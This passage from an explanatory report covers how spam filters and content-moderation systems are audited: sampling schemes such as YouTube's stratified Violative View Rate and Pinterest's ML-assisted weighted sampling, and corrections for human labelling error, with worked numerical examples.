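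According to Validity, Microsoft indicates that each vote typically represents 50,000 to 100,000 users. Validity concludes that five junk votes represent at least 250,000 recipients, but it is wrong to treat that figure as a minimum. A count this small could easily have been two or ten by chance, so at 50,000 recipients per vote the true number might be anywhere from about 80,000 to 580,000.

Certified senders can monitor the votes on their own mail. Microsoft's public help page and its public page for senders describe how the panel improves the filter, but neither gives the filter's false positive rate or recall as measured with the panel.

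It isn't clear whether Google runs a comparable panel for Gmail. Google must have had labels for both delivered and junked mail to calculate the two error rates it announced in 2015. The user clicks that Kumaran lists among the filter's signals are not a random sample.

### Human graders for business mail

The filter for business mail in Exchange Online also learns from Outlook.com users' feedback, according to Microsoft's *Examine outbound spam filtering*. But people get different mail at work, so an error rate measured on a consumer panel may not apply to business mail.

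Business customers can use Microsoft's security service, Defender for Office 365, to report individual messages that they think the filter misjudged. As Microsoft describes the process, its software first scans the message again. If the verdict changes, the analysis stops, because the filter now classifies the message correctly. Otherwise, automated and human graders examine the message, including its links, attachments and QR codes. Microsoft applies the resulting label to similar messages, moves any that it delivered to the wrong place, and uses the label to retrain the filter.

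Microsoft's pages differ on how much the human graders can read. In describing how it uses the labels, Microsoft says the graders review anonymised information about the header and body. In its instructions for reporting messages, it warns that its staff might read submitted messages and attachments, which it normally doesn't permit for customer data. It treats the submission as the organisation's permission. Microsoft does no human grading for US government customers, because their data isn't allowed to leave the organisation.

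Software is taking over some of the grading. Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM503112* (2025) describes an AI system that grades reported phishing messages and explains its verdicts in plain language. PUPUWEB, which reproduces Microsoft's notice to customers, dates the rollout to November 2025. Administrators can now dispute a verdict, according to *Microsoft MVP (Most Valuable Professional) Mona Ghadiri's Perspective on Enhancing Security Workflow*.

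These graded messages help correct particular mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often the filter errs. Customers submit only messages that somebody noticed, and the second scan removes mistakes that the filter has since learned to avoid. If graders find the filter was wrong about 60 of 100 submitted messages, its error rate on all mail could still be 1% or 0.01%. To measure that rate, an organisation would have to draw messages at random from its own inboxes, junk folders and quarantine, and ask the recipients about them.

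## Sampling posts and views when violations are rare

When one view in 1,000 goes to forbidden content, a simple random sample of 10,000 views contains about ten violations. That count is compatible with a true prevalence from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. If the next sample of the same size had 15 violations, the platform couldn't tell whether people were seeing more forbidden content or the second sample contained more of it by chance.

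To estimate a prevalence p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, auditors need to label about

(1.96/r)² × (1 − p)/p

randomly drawn views. Wei and colleagues calculated the number for several levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Labels to get within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

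At one minute per label, the 95,941 labels in the bottom row would take about 1,600 hours, and the estimate could still be off by a fifth.

Violations are often this rare in practice. Meta estimated that nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. A range that narrow would require about 1.15 million randomly sampled views. Even if the range was twice as wide before rounding, Meta would need about 290,000. Companies avoid labelling so many by sampling more heavily from the views most likely to contain violations, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

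### Why platforms sample views

Facebook compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Its auditors sample views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one.

Suppose 100,000 posts receive ten million views in a day, and 100 of the posts break the rules. Ninety-nine of those 100 get ten views each, and the other gets 50,000. The violations are 0.1% of the posts but get 0.51% of the views.

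A random sample of 10,000 posts would miss the widely seen one nine times out of ten, and auditors who added up the views of the sampled posts would then estimate prevalence at about 0.01%. One time in ten, the sample would include that post and the estimate would be almost 5%. A random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 51 violating views, and the estimate would usually fall between about 0.4% and 0.65%. Auditors would also have less work, because about 50 of the violating views would be of the same post, which they would need to label only once.

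A forbidden post may get views because nobody detects it, it is waiting for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or the platform finds it late. Facebook wants prevalence to cover all of these cases, so the sample has to include views of posts that the platform has since removed. Otherwise, a slow filter would look as good as a fast one.

Meta counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and another if the person clicks to enlarge a photo. Its auditors check the whole post even if the person saw only part of it, so a view of an album can count as violating because of a photo the person never reached. If Meta covers a violent video with a warning screen, views from before the warning still count. YouTube counts a view when someone watches a video for any length of time.

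### Drawing more heavily where violations are likely

In stratified sampling, a company divides views into categories, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Meta does this for some types of violation. For example, if people see a violation more often in Groups than in Feed, the main stream of posts, Meta says it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

To estimate overall prevalence, the company multiplies the violation rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of all views and adds the results. The same inverse-probability weighting would have corrected the Hotmail panel, but here the company samples unevenly on purpose.

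For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when the number spent on each stratum is proportional to

W × √(p(1 − p)),

where W is the stratum's share of all views and p is its violation rate. A large stratum needs more labels because an error there affects more of the total. A stratum with almost no violations needs fewer, because its samples hardly differ from one another. The company doesn't know p in advance, so it can label a small pilot sample from each stratum first.

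Wei and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million comments from news sites, using a classifier to sort the comments by how likely they were to be toxic. The best settings saved up to half of the labels needed for a plain random sample. They then looked for personal attacks in six communities on the discussion site Reddit and estimated savings of 15% to 42%. They had trained the classifier used on Reddit on comments from a different community, so even a score designed for somewhat different material can save labour.

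A bad classifier wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide what counts as a violation. If the classifier puts many violations in the "safe" stratum, auditors find some of them in that stratum's sample and multiply the violation rate there by the stratum's large share of views.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimates its violation rate with variants of importance sampling, which draws some items more often than others and then weights them to correct for the uneven selection. A plain random sample would also be right on average, but it would have to be large because violations are rare, and YouTube needs new estimates regularly.

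### Barnett's assessment of YouTube

In 2021 Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess how YouTube calculates its Violative View Rate. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes a classifier that gives each video a risk score from 0 to 1. YouTube uses the scores to divide views into four strata, and puts views of videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, into a fifth. Every day it draws views at random from each stratum, and trained reviewers judge the videos.

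Each day, YouTube adjusts the number it draws from each stratum based on violation rates over the previous 90 days. Barnett illustrates the method with an invented population of views and a sample of 4,000, which is about how many YouTube draws in a day. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Violations expected | Effect of one more violation on the estimate |
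|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 | 0.038 points |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 4.1 | 0.012 points |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 | 5.8 | 0.009 points |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 | 12.8 | 0.004 points |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 | 0.017 points |
| All | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | 24.4 | |

A plain random sample of 4,000 views would contain only about eight violations, a third as many as the stratified sample. Matching the stratified sample's precision would take a plain sample of about 6,900 views, or 1.7 times as many. The gain is less than threefold because more than half of the stratified sample's violations come from the high-risk stratum, where each one changes the estimate very little.

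The stratified estimate depends heavily on the lowest-risk stratum, where auditors expect to find about one violation a day. Finding two would raise that day's estimate by almost a fifth.

One day's estimate is therefore very rough, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 percentage points on a prevalence of 0.20%. Averaging the 91 days of a quarter reduces the margin to about 0.011 points, which agrees with the 0.01 points YouTube was publishing at the time.

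Barnett concluded that the method is "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He also tested whether five strata were too few. Splitting each of the four scored strata in two reduced the standard deviation of the estimate by only 4%, and moving the boundaries between strata didn't help. He approved of YouTube's use of human reviewers, who can consult more experienced colleagues or language experts. YouTube waits 14 days after the end of a quarter before it calculates the rate, which leaves time to correct mistaken labels.

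His criticisms were mild. When violation rates change quickly, a 90-day average may be a poor guide to where violations are now, so he suggested that YouTube consider a shorter period, such as 30 days. He also recommended periodically re-examining the risk score and continuing to monitor reviewers' reliability.

The endorsement covers the sampling design and the formulas. Barnett read internal documents and interviewed YouTube's staff, but he had no access to the data or the code, and he didn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. He didn't re-check any labels either, so he relies on the procedures YouTube described when he writes that labelling errors are unlikely to be common. He therefore couldn't confirm that YouTube's software carries out the design correctly or that the published rate is right.

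He also misstates the Violative View Rate in his conclusion as about 0.01%, or one view in 10,000, although his table gives 0.18% for the latest quarter. He seems to have confused the rate with its margin of error.

Barnett is too optimistic in expecting the daily adjustments to "blunt or even prevent" any loss of precision when the risk score gets worse. If the score in his example became useless, so that every stratum had a violation rate of 0.20%, the standard deviation would rise from 0.054 to 0.081 percentage points under the old allocation. Adjusting the sample sizes would lower it only to 0.071, the same as a plain random sample, because the strata would no longer separate risky videos from safe ones.

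YouTube has changed how much of each quarter it samples, which affects comparisons over time. YouTube (2021) announced a fall of more than 70% since 2017, but that figure compares a full quarter in 2020 with only the last 28 days of a quarter in 2017. YouTube also warns that for about four weeks in March and April 2020, early in the pandemic, it had too few reviewers to label every sampled video, so some data from those weeks may not be representative.

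### How Pinterest draws its sample

Pinterest, where people save and share images called Pins, gives every item its own chance of selection rather than just dividing views into a few strata. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company has run it daily for more than a year.

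Each day, software lists every item that had at least one view and counts its views. It then looks up a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. New items may not have a score yet, so the software can give them the day's median score. It then calculates a weight for each item:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views and s is the risk score. The exponent ν sets how strongly views affect the weight, and γ sets how strongly the risk score does. The small positive number ε is a floor that keeps an item with a score near zero from having no chance at all.

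If γ is zero, the draw depends only on views. If ν is also zero, every item has the same chance of being drawn. Pinterest normally sets both to 1, so the weight is the number of views times the risk score plus the floor. An item with 1,000 views and a score of 0.5 then has about the same chance as one with 10,000 views and a score of 0.05.

An item's chance of selection on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

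p = w / Σw.

Pinterest can draw the sample in a single pass through its tens of millions of items. For each item, the software picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/w. It keeps the items with the smallest results, up to the number Pinterest wants to label. Items with large weights are more likely to be kept because their results tend to be smaller. Because this procedure never picks the same item twice, the formula for p is an approximation, but a close one as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

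Pinterest has a language model label the sampled items, with human checks. The estimate of prevalence is

Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p),

where the sums run over the sampled items and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p is inverse-probability weighting again. With Pinterest's usual settings the views cancel out, and an item's influence is proportional to 1/(s + ε). An item with a score of 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

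### A five-item example

Suppose a platform has five items with 10,000 views in total and sets the floor ε at 0.01. The only violation is item D, which has 800 views, so the true prevalence is 8%. The software makes 20 draws and can pick the same item more than once. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table shows each item drawn in exact proportion to its chance of being picked.

| Item | Views (C) | Score (s) | Weight (w) | Chance per draw (p) | Draws | Each draw counts as (C/p) | Label |
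|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.03 | 200 | 0.20 | 4 | 25,000 | Legitimate |
| B | 3,000 | 0.04 | 150 | 0.15 | 3 | 20,000 | Legitimate |
| C | 1,000 | 0.09 | 100 | 0.10 | 2 | 10,000 | Legitimate |
| D | 800 | 0.49 | 400 | 0.40 | 8 | 2,000 | Violating |
| E | 200 | 0.74 | 150 | 0.15 | 3 | 1,333 | Legitimate |

Item A, for instance, has a weight of 5,000 × (0.03 + 0.01) = 200. The weights add up to 1,000, so item A has a 0.20 chance of being selected on each draw.

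Eight of the 20 draws, or 40%, are violations, which is far too high as an estimate of prevalence. In the weighted calculation, the eight draws of D count as 8 × 2,000 = 16,000. All 20 draws together count as 100,000 + 60,000 + 20,000 + 16,000 + 4,000 = 200,000. Dividing 16,000 by 200,000 gives the correct prevalence, 8%.

Item E has the highest risk score but is legitimate, so it adds nothing to the count of violations. An item's score affects how often it is sampled, but only its label determines whether it counts as a violation.

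Real draws would not match the probabilities this closely. If D came up nine times and A three, the estimate would be 18,000/177,000, or about 10%.

Pinterest can use the same sample to estimate prevalence in one country or one part of the site, because it stores where each sampled item's views came from. Suppose 600 of D's views came from search results, and the logs record 2,000 search views in total. The eight draws of D then give an estimate of (8 × 600/0.40)/20 = 600 violating views in search, or 30%. Small segments contain few sampled violations, so their estimates have wide margins of error.

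### How much the risk score helps

Over a year, Dobi and colleagues compared Pinterest's method, which uses the score as well as views, with sampling by views alone. With the same number of labels, the share of violations in Pinterest's sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high in three policy areas.

As in Barnett's example, precision doesn't improve in proportion to the extra violations, because most of them have high risk scores and so get little weight in the estimate. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to show how the interval changes. They generated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000.

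Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval about 46% narrower. A sample drawn by views alone would need about 34,000 labels to produce an equally narrow interval. The gain depends on how good the score is, and the simulated score was quite good, averaging 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for legitimate items.

If a little emphasis on the score helps, more might seem better. The simulation shows where this stops being true.

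| γ | Effective sample size, out of 10,000 draws | Width of the interval, compared with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | about 4,300 | 1 |
| 2 | about 800 | about 0.85 times |
| 4 | about 100 | 2.9 times |

At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at the recommended γ = 1 and about 1.5 times as wide as with no risk score. Items with low scores were so unlikely to be sampled that the few selected had enormous influence on the estimates. The estimates were also 7.5% too high on average, because the formula divides one estimated total by another and becomes unstable when a few items dominate both.

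Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that produces enough violations in the sample. Setting γ to 2 narrowed the interval further in the simulation but left much less margin for a few unusual items.

Effective sample size is a way to measure how unevenly the draws count. If a draw counts as a = C/p, then

effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa².

When every draw counts equally, this is the number of draws. In the five-item example, it is about 10 for 20 draws, because the four draws of A make up half of the total.

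In the example, 20 draws with the score are better than ten without it. The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points with the score and about 12 with draws based on views alone. The score helps because it puts more violations in the sample. Effective sample size doesn't reflect this benefit because it depends on how unequal the weights are, not on how many violations the sample contains.

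Dobi and colleagues blur this distinction when they suggest a rule of thumb for planning: the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(prevalence/effective sample size), provided the weights don't vary too much. For γ = 1 in their own simulation, the rule would predict an interval about 50% wider than with no risk score, but the actual interval was 46% narrower. A very small effective sample size is still a useful warning that a few items dominate the estimate, as they did at γ = 4.

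### When the risk score gets worse

Spammers and other rule-breakers change their behaviour, so a risk score tends to become less accurate. This doesn't bias the estimate. On each draw, an item has chance p of selection and counts as C/p if it is selected, so its average contribution is

p × C/p = C.

The chance cancels out, so the item contributes its true number of views on average, whether its score was good or bad. The company only has to record the chance it used.

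The estimate does become less precise. Suppose the score of item D in the example falls from 0.49 to 0.04 because its maker has learned to fool the classifier. Its chance on each draw drops from 40% to about 6%, and each draw of it now counts as 12,800 instead of 2,000. The average over many samples is still about right, but more than a quarter of samples would miss D and give a prevalence estimate of zero, while others would give one that is far too high. The margin of error almost doubles, to about 13 points, which is larger than it would be if the sample were drawn without scores.

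The usual formula for the margin of error can hide this loss of precision. A sample that misses D contains no violations, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as it did for a clean sample of removals. If a platform has only a few widely seen violations with low scores, most samples may miss them, and both the estimate and the margin of error will then be too low.

The problem does not show up in the effective sample size either. In this example, the effective sample size rises from about 10 to about 15 because the weights are now more equal.

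Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the score in their simulation less accurate. A moderately degraded score widened the interval by 27% and a severely degraded one by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, but effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations. Even the severely degraded score gave a slightly narrower interval than no score.

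When Pinterest updates the model that produces the scores, it draws samples with both the old and the new version and checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error. So far, updates have modestly changed the margin of error but have not shifted the estimate.

### What weighting can't repair

Some content has no chance of entering the sample, like the mail that Hotmail deleted before its poll. Pinterest's floor applies only to items in its view logs. If an app fails to record some views, or the company leaves part of the service out of the logs, those views can't be sampled, whatever the value of ε.

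Meta's prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views. If prevalence were 0.08% in a measured 90% of views and 0.8% in the other 10%, the overall figure would be about 0.15%, nearly double the published 0.08%. Meta also doesn't sample every part of its services for every type of violation. Its auditors work in multiple languages, but the company enforces its rules in many more.

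The prevalence measure excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. If harassment moved from public comments to private messages, measured prevalence would fall even if people received just as much abuse. YouTube leaves out livestreams unless their owners keep them as ordinary videos, so it doesn't count violations in broadcasts that aren't kept.

Prevalence also doesn't show how the harm is distributed among users. A hundred views of forbidden posts count the same whether one person had all of them or 100 people had one each. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of daily users who saw at least one violation. That would require a different design, such as sampling users first and then some of each user's views.

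Better sampling also doesn't correct for violations that auditors fail to recognise. If none of them knows that a harmless-looking phrase is a coded insult, they will label every post that contains it as legitimate. More labels would only narrow the interval around an estimate that is too low. YouTube acknowledges that its published intervals don't account for the quality of its reviewers' decisions.

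A change in how auditors work can also shift the estimate by more than its margin of error. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to reviewer training and procedures, as it had for bullying on Facebook.

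## Labelling the sample and correcting for human error

The people who label an audit sample also make mistakes, sometimes more often than the filter they are checking. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite studies in which people mislabelled 3% to 7% of email. In a laboratory test, one of the best spam filters of the time misclassified less than 0.5%.

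An audit counts every disagreement between the filter and the auditor as a mistake by the filter. If auditors mislabel 6% of messages, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will have a measured error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. The measured rate is highest when the auditors and the filter never err on the same message, because their error rates add up, and lowest when the auditors also mislabel every message the filter gets wrong, because shared mistakes look like agreement. A filter with a true error rate of 1% could measure anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the audit might rank it ahead of the better filter.

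### Volunteers sorting other people's mail

Few collections of real email have both careful labels and labels from ordinary people. One exception is a set of messages from the energy company Enron, which became public during a criminal investigation. The organisers of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which tests search and filtering software, labelled these messages carefully in 2005. *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a website where visitors sorted the same messages into spam and "ham", meaning genuine mail.

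The volunteers were wrong 6.7% of the time. They accepted some of the crudest phishing messages as genuine and often marked jokes and a sales team's discussions as spam, according to Boing Boing's *Spotting spam is hard for humans* (2006). The original recipients would probably have recognised their colleagues' jokes.

It is also possible to estimate how often auditors err without any expert labels, by comparing two auditors' labels for the same items. Cormack and Kołcz did this for 80,476 messages and found that two volunteer labels disagreed on 10% of them. If each label has the same chance e of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, two labels disagree with probability

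2e(1 − e).

If two labels for the same message disagree 10% of the time, and mistakes are independent and equally likely on every message, the error rate is a little over 5%. The true rate is higher if the mistakes are concentrated in a few hard messages. For example, if reviewers split evenly on a fifth of the messages and never err on the rest, two labels still disagree 10% of the time, but about 10% of labels are wrong.

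### Pooling the verdicts of several filters

A filter can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out during training. Cormack and Kołcz used this to build a better set of labels. They ran 17 filters on the same messages and converted each filter's scores into estimates of how likely a message was to be spam. They combined the estimates using logistic regression, a statistical method that set each filter's weight from the data. The combined results replaced the volunteers' labels as the standard for measuring errors.

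| Filter | Error rate by volunteers' labels | By TREC organisers' labels | By pooled verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 17 | 6.76% | 1.82% | 0.85% |
| Bogofilter, an open-source filter | 7.35% | 2.88% | 2.01% |
| Worst of the 17 | 9.71% | 5.99% | 5.37% |

The worst filter made about 1.4 times as many mistakes as the best according to the volunteers' labels, but more than six times as many according to the pooled verdicts.

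The lower error rates don't prove that the pooled verdicts are right, since those verdicts come partly from the filters being tested. Cormack and Kołcz therefore also compared pairs of label sets by re-judging only the messages on which the two sets disagreed. A third judge labels each of these messages, and the set that matches the judge more often is the more accurate one. The judge can make many mistakes, as long as they are independent of both sets and the judge is right more than half the time.

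The organisers and the volunteers disagreed on 5,535 messages, about 7% of the total. A second volunteer label agreed with the organisers on 4,068 of these and with the first volunteer on 1,467. The organisers' labels were clearly better, even though the second volunteers were no more reliable than the first. In a similar comparison, the best filter's labels were better than the organisers'.

That last result depends on what counts as the truth, which Cormack and Kołcz define as the opinion of most volunteers. The organisers applied a written definition of spam and labelled 57.5% of the messages as spam, compared with the volunteers' 59.6%, so some of the organisers' "errors" may come from following a different definition. A platform that wants to enforce its own rules would need a judge who knows them.

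Pooling can also hide mistakes that all the filters make. Cormack and Kołcz call this risk "group think", because all their filters judge messages only by their text. If a well-written phishing message fools every filter, the pooled verdict will be wrong and every filter will be scored as correct. An auditor may still catch the message, so a mail service should have someone re-judge any message on which the auditor and the pool disagree.

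Cormack and Kołcz also tried pooling on a second collection, in which customers of a large email provider had labelled their own mail. The lowest measured error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. Here, however, some of the labels that pooling overruled may have correctly reflected what the recipient wanted.

### When recipients disagree about the same message

More careful labelling can't settle disagreements over gray mail, the term Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) use in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* for messages that people could reasonably consider either spam or good. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited commercial email from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider it spam. People also change their minds, for example when they tire of a newsletter and start reporting it instead of unsubscribing.

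The Hotmail panel can be used to measure how often recipients disagree about what is spam, because mass mailings reach many people with nearly identical messages. Chang and colleagues looked for mailings with at least five copies among the nearly 2.7 million messages that the panel labelled in April and May 2007, and found 848,153 messages in such mailings. About a quarter of these messages were gray mail, defined as mailings that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam. Gray mail therefore made up at least 8.1% of all the labelled mail.

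Some of those disagreements may be labelling mistakes. If recipients mislabel 5% of messages, about 23% of five-copy mailings that everyone actually agrees on will have at least one wrong label, enough to reach the 20% or 80% boundary. A 20-copy mailing would need four wrong labels to reach it, which would happen less than 2% of the time. Yih and colleagues had required more than ten copies, which is safer but misses smaller mailings.

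When recipients disagree about a mailing, a filter that gives them all the same verdict does best by following the majority. Chang and colleagues calculated that even this ideal filter would junk 23,749 messages that their recipients wanted and deliver 17,319 that their recipients considered spam. These 41,068 errors are 4.8% of the messages in mailings. Chang and colleagues report a rate of 1.54% because they divide by all the labelled mail and assume no errors outside the mailings.

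Both percentages are probably too low. Chang and colleagues also give 41,068 as the number of mailings, so one of the two figures may be a misprint. The share they report for gray mail implies at least 43,000 errors, because at least a fifth of the recipients of each gray mailing must disagree with the majority.

The 23,749 wrongly junked messages would be 2.1% of all the good mail, about 40 times the false positive rate that Google announced for Gmail in 2015. A filter would have to deliver most gray mail, even to people who consider it spam, to get close to Google's rate on the Hotmail mail.

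A company can remove this problem from its statistics by giving every copy of a mailing the label most people gave it. Chang and colleagues tried this separately on the data used to train a filter and the data used to test it. Relabelling the training data barely helped, but relabelling the test data made the filter look much better even though its decisions hadn't changed.

Their preferred solution was to adjust the filter's threshold for each person, based on how much of that person's mail was spam. They tested it on mail from senders with a mixed record, allowing the filter to junk 10% of the good messages. The share of spam caught rose from 38% to 61%.

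Content moderation is different because a platform's rules are supposed to produce the same decision whoever applies them. But reasonable auditors can disagree about whether a joke is an insult. According to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, one to five raters per item, the usual number in AI evaluation, is often too few to capture such disagreement. Suppose 60% of trained auditors would call a post violating. A majority vote of three auditors would label it violating only about 65% of the time, so the label would depend heavily on who was on the panel. The platform would need to clarify its rule to make the label reliable.

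### The correction formula

If a company knows how often its auditors err, it can correct its estimates. Let θ be the true share of violations among the sampled items, r the share of real violations that auditors recognise (their recall), and f the share of legitimate items that they wrongly call violating (their false positive rate). The share that auditors label as violating is then

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

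The first term is the violations they recognise and the second is their false alarms. Rearranging gives

θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

Dobi and colleagues use this formula at Pinterest and credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose that 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and that auditors recognise 90% of violations and wrongly condemn 0.1% of legitimate items. In a million views, they would produce these labels:

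| | Violating views | Legitimate views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Labelled violating | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |

Measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true value, even though the auditors are right about 99.9% of the time. More than half of the items they label as violations are legitimate. The corrected estimate is (0.19% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%.

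False alarms matter so much here because almost everything the auditors see is legitimate. Halving their recall to 45% would lower measured prevalence only to about 0.14%, while doubling their false positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 0.29%. Missed violations matter more when violations are more common. With the original error rates, auditors overestimate prevalence when the true figure is below about 1% and underestimate it when the true figure is higher.

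The same formula works for precision, where most of the items are violations. Suppose auditors review 1,000 removals and confirm 910 of them, for a measured precision of 91%. They clear 5% of real violations and condemn 10% of innocent posts, so r is 95% and f is 10%. The true precision is

(0.91 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.953,

or about 95%. Of the 1,000 removals, 953 were correct and 47 were wrong. The auditors wrongly cleared about 48 of the correct removals and missed about five of the wrongful ones, so they reported 90 mistakes, almost twice the true number.

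Human error could also make measured precision too high. If auditors can see that the system removed a post, they may be reluctant to overrule it. Suppose they wrongly clear only 1% of real violations but uphold the removal of 60% of posts that broke no rules. A measured precision of 91% would then mean a true precision of about 79%, and the removals would include more than twice as many mistakes as the auditors reported.

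Facebook's published precision in mid-2026 was also about 91%, but readers can't make this correction because Meta doesn't give its auditors' error rates alongside it. Meta acknowledges that the people who label its samples sometimes make mistakes in both directions, but writes that this typically doesn't affect the measurement. At a precision of 91%, that would be true only if the mistakes were very rare or nearly cancelled out. For example, if auditors cleared 1% of the real violations, they would have to wrongly label about 10% of the innocent posts as violations to balance it.

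### Measuring the auditors' own mistakes

To estimate r and f, a company needs a gold set, meaning items that experts have labelled with special care. The auditors label the same items without seeing the experts' answers, and the company then compares the two sets of labels.

Estimating f takes the most work when violations are rare. If auditors wrongly mark ten of the gold set's 10,000 legitimate items as violations, the estimate of f is 0.1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. In the prevalence example, that uncertainty alone means the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.17%. Reducing the margin to 0.02 points would take about 96,000 legitimate items. The corrected prevalence can even be negative if auditors happen to make fewer false alarms in the sample than in the gold set.

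The correction also depends on how items are chosen for the gold set. Suppose 1% of legitimate posts get half of all legitimate views, and auditors wrongly label 0.3% of these popular posts as violations but only 0.1% of the others. In a gold set drawn from posts at random, their false positive rate would be about 0.1%, but weighted by views it would be 0.2%. If true prevalence were 0.1% and auditors recognised 90% of violations, a correction using the lower rate would estimate prevalence at about 0.21%. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the gold set by the same random procedure as the audit sample and weighting it the same way.

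A gold set with many violations can also make auditors look better than they are. People tend to overlook violations when they rarely see them, so auditors may recognise 90% of violations in a test where half the items are violating but a smaller share in an ordinary sample.

Because of this added uncertainty, Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure to its staff and monitors r and f separately. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, that threshold is 0.019%, and the auditors' actual rate of 0.1% is more than five times as high.

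### Two auditors and a tiebreaker

A company can also reduce labelling mistakes before it calculates the estimate. Meta may have two people label an item in its precision sample, and if they disagree, it asks a third to decide. It doesn't publish how often it does this.

If each auditor is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final label is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. The third auditor is needed for fewer than one item in ten, so the method takes only slightly more work than having two people label everything.

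In practice, auditors have the same training and instructions, so they make some of the same mistakes. Suppose they all misread the rule in the same way on 2% of items, and each errs independently on 3% of the rest. A single auditor is still wrong about 5% of the time, but the final label is now wrong about 2.3% of the time. The tiebreaker never sees the shared mistakes, because the first two auditors agree on them.

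Pinterest tested how much extra reviewers help by comparing reviewers' labels with experts' labels in two policy areas. Using the majority label of three reviewers instead of a single trained reviewer's label raised the share of violations recognised by 3.3 percentage points in one area and 2.8 in the other. It also lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 and 1.3 points, respectively.

A fall of 1.9 points means that single reviewers had wrongly marked at least 1.9% of the legitimate items in that test as violations. If they did the same in a random sample of views with a true prevalence of 0.1%, they would measure prevalence at about 2%, 20 times the true figure. Their error rate on ordinary posts is probably much lower, since expert test sets tend to include difficult cases. Even so, a company can't assume that trained reviewers are accurate enough to measure rare violations.

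### When training changes the estimate

Measured nudity on Instagram rose from about 0.065% to 0.10% of views at the end of 2025, which Meta attributed mainly to reviewer training and procedures. Meta had given the same main reason a quarter earlier, when measured nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram.

Training could have produced the later rise on Instagram in at least two ways. Auditors may have learned to recognise more violations. If they raised no false alarms, and the share of violations they caught rose from 60% to about 92%, measured prevalence would rise from 0.065% to 0.10% with no change in what people saw. Alternatively, auditors may have become too strict. Wrongly labelling another 35 of every 100,000 legitimate views as violations would produce the same increase.

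In the first case, people had been seeing more nudity all along than Meta reported. In the second, the new figure is too high. Meta describes the changes as improvements, which suggests the first explanation, but its published figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

The company could have its newly trained auditors relabel some of the previous quarter's sample to check whether the labelling or the content changed. If the old sample now gives 0.10% as well, the training explains the rise. Pinterest periodically relabels past samples so that its figures remain comparable as its policies change.

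If training leads auditors to label more posts as violating, measured prevalence rises, and so does measured precision, because the auditors confirm more removals. If the same auditors label the samples for both measures, some of the recent improvement in Instagram's precision may come from the training. Meta has not published a breakdown that would show how much.

### Scoring moderators by agreement

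Companies use similar checks to score moderators, with serious consequences for their jobs. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes the system at a site in Phoenix, Arizona, run by the contractor Cognizant. Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions. A Cognizant quality assurance worker re-checked them, and Facebook employees audited some of those re-checks.

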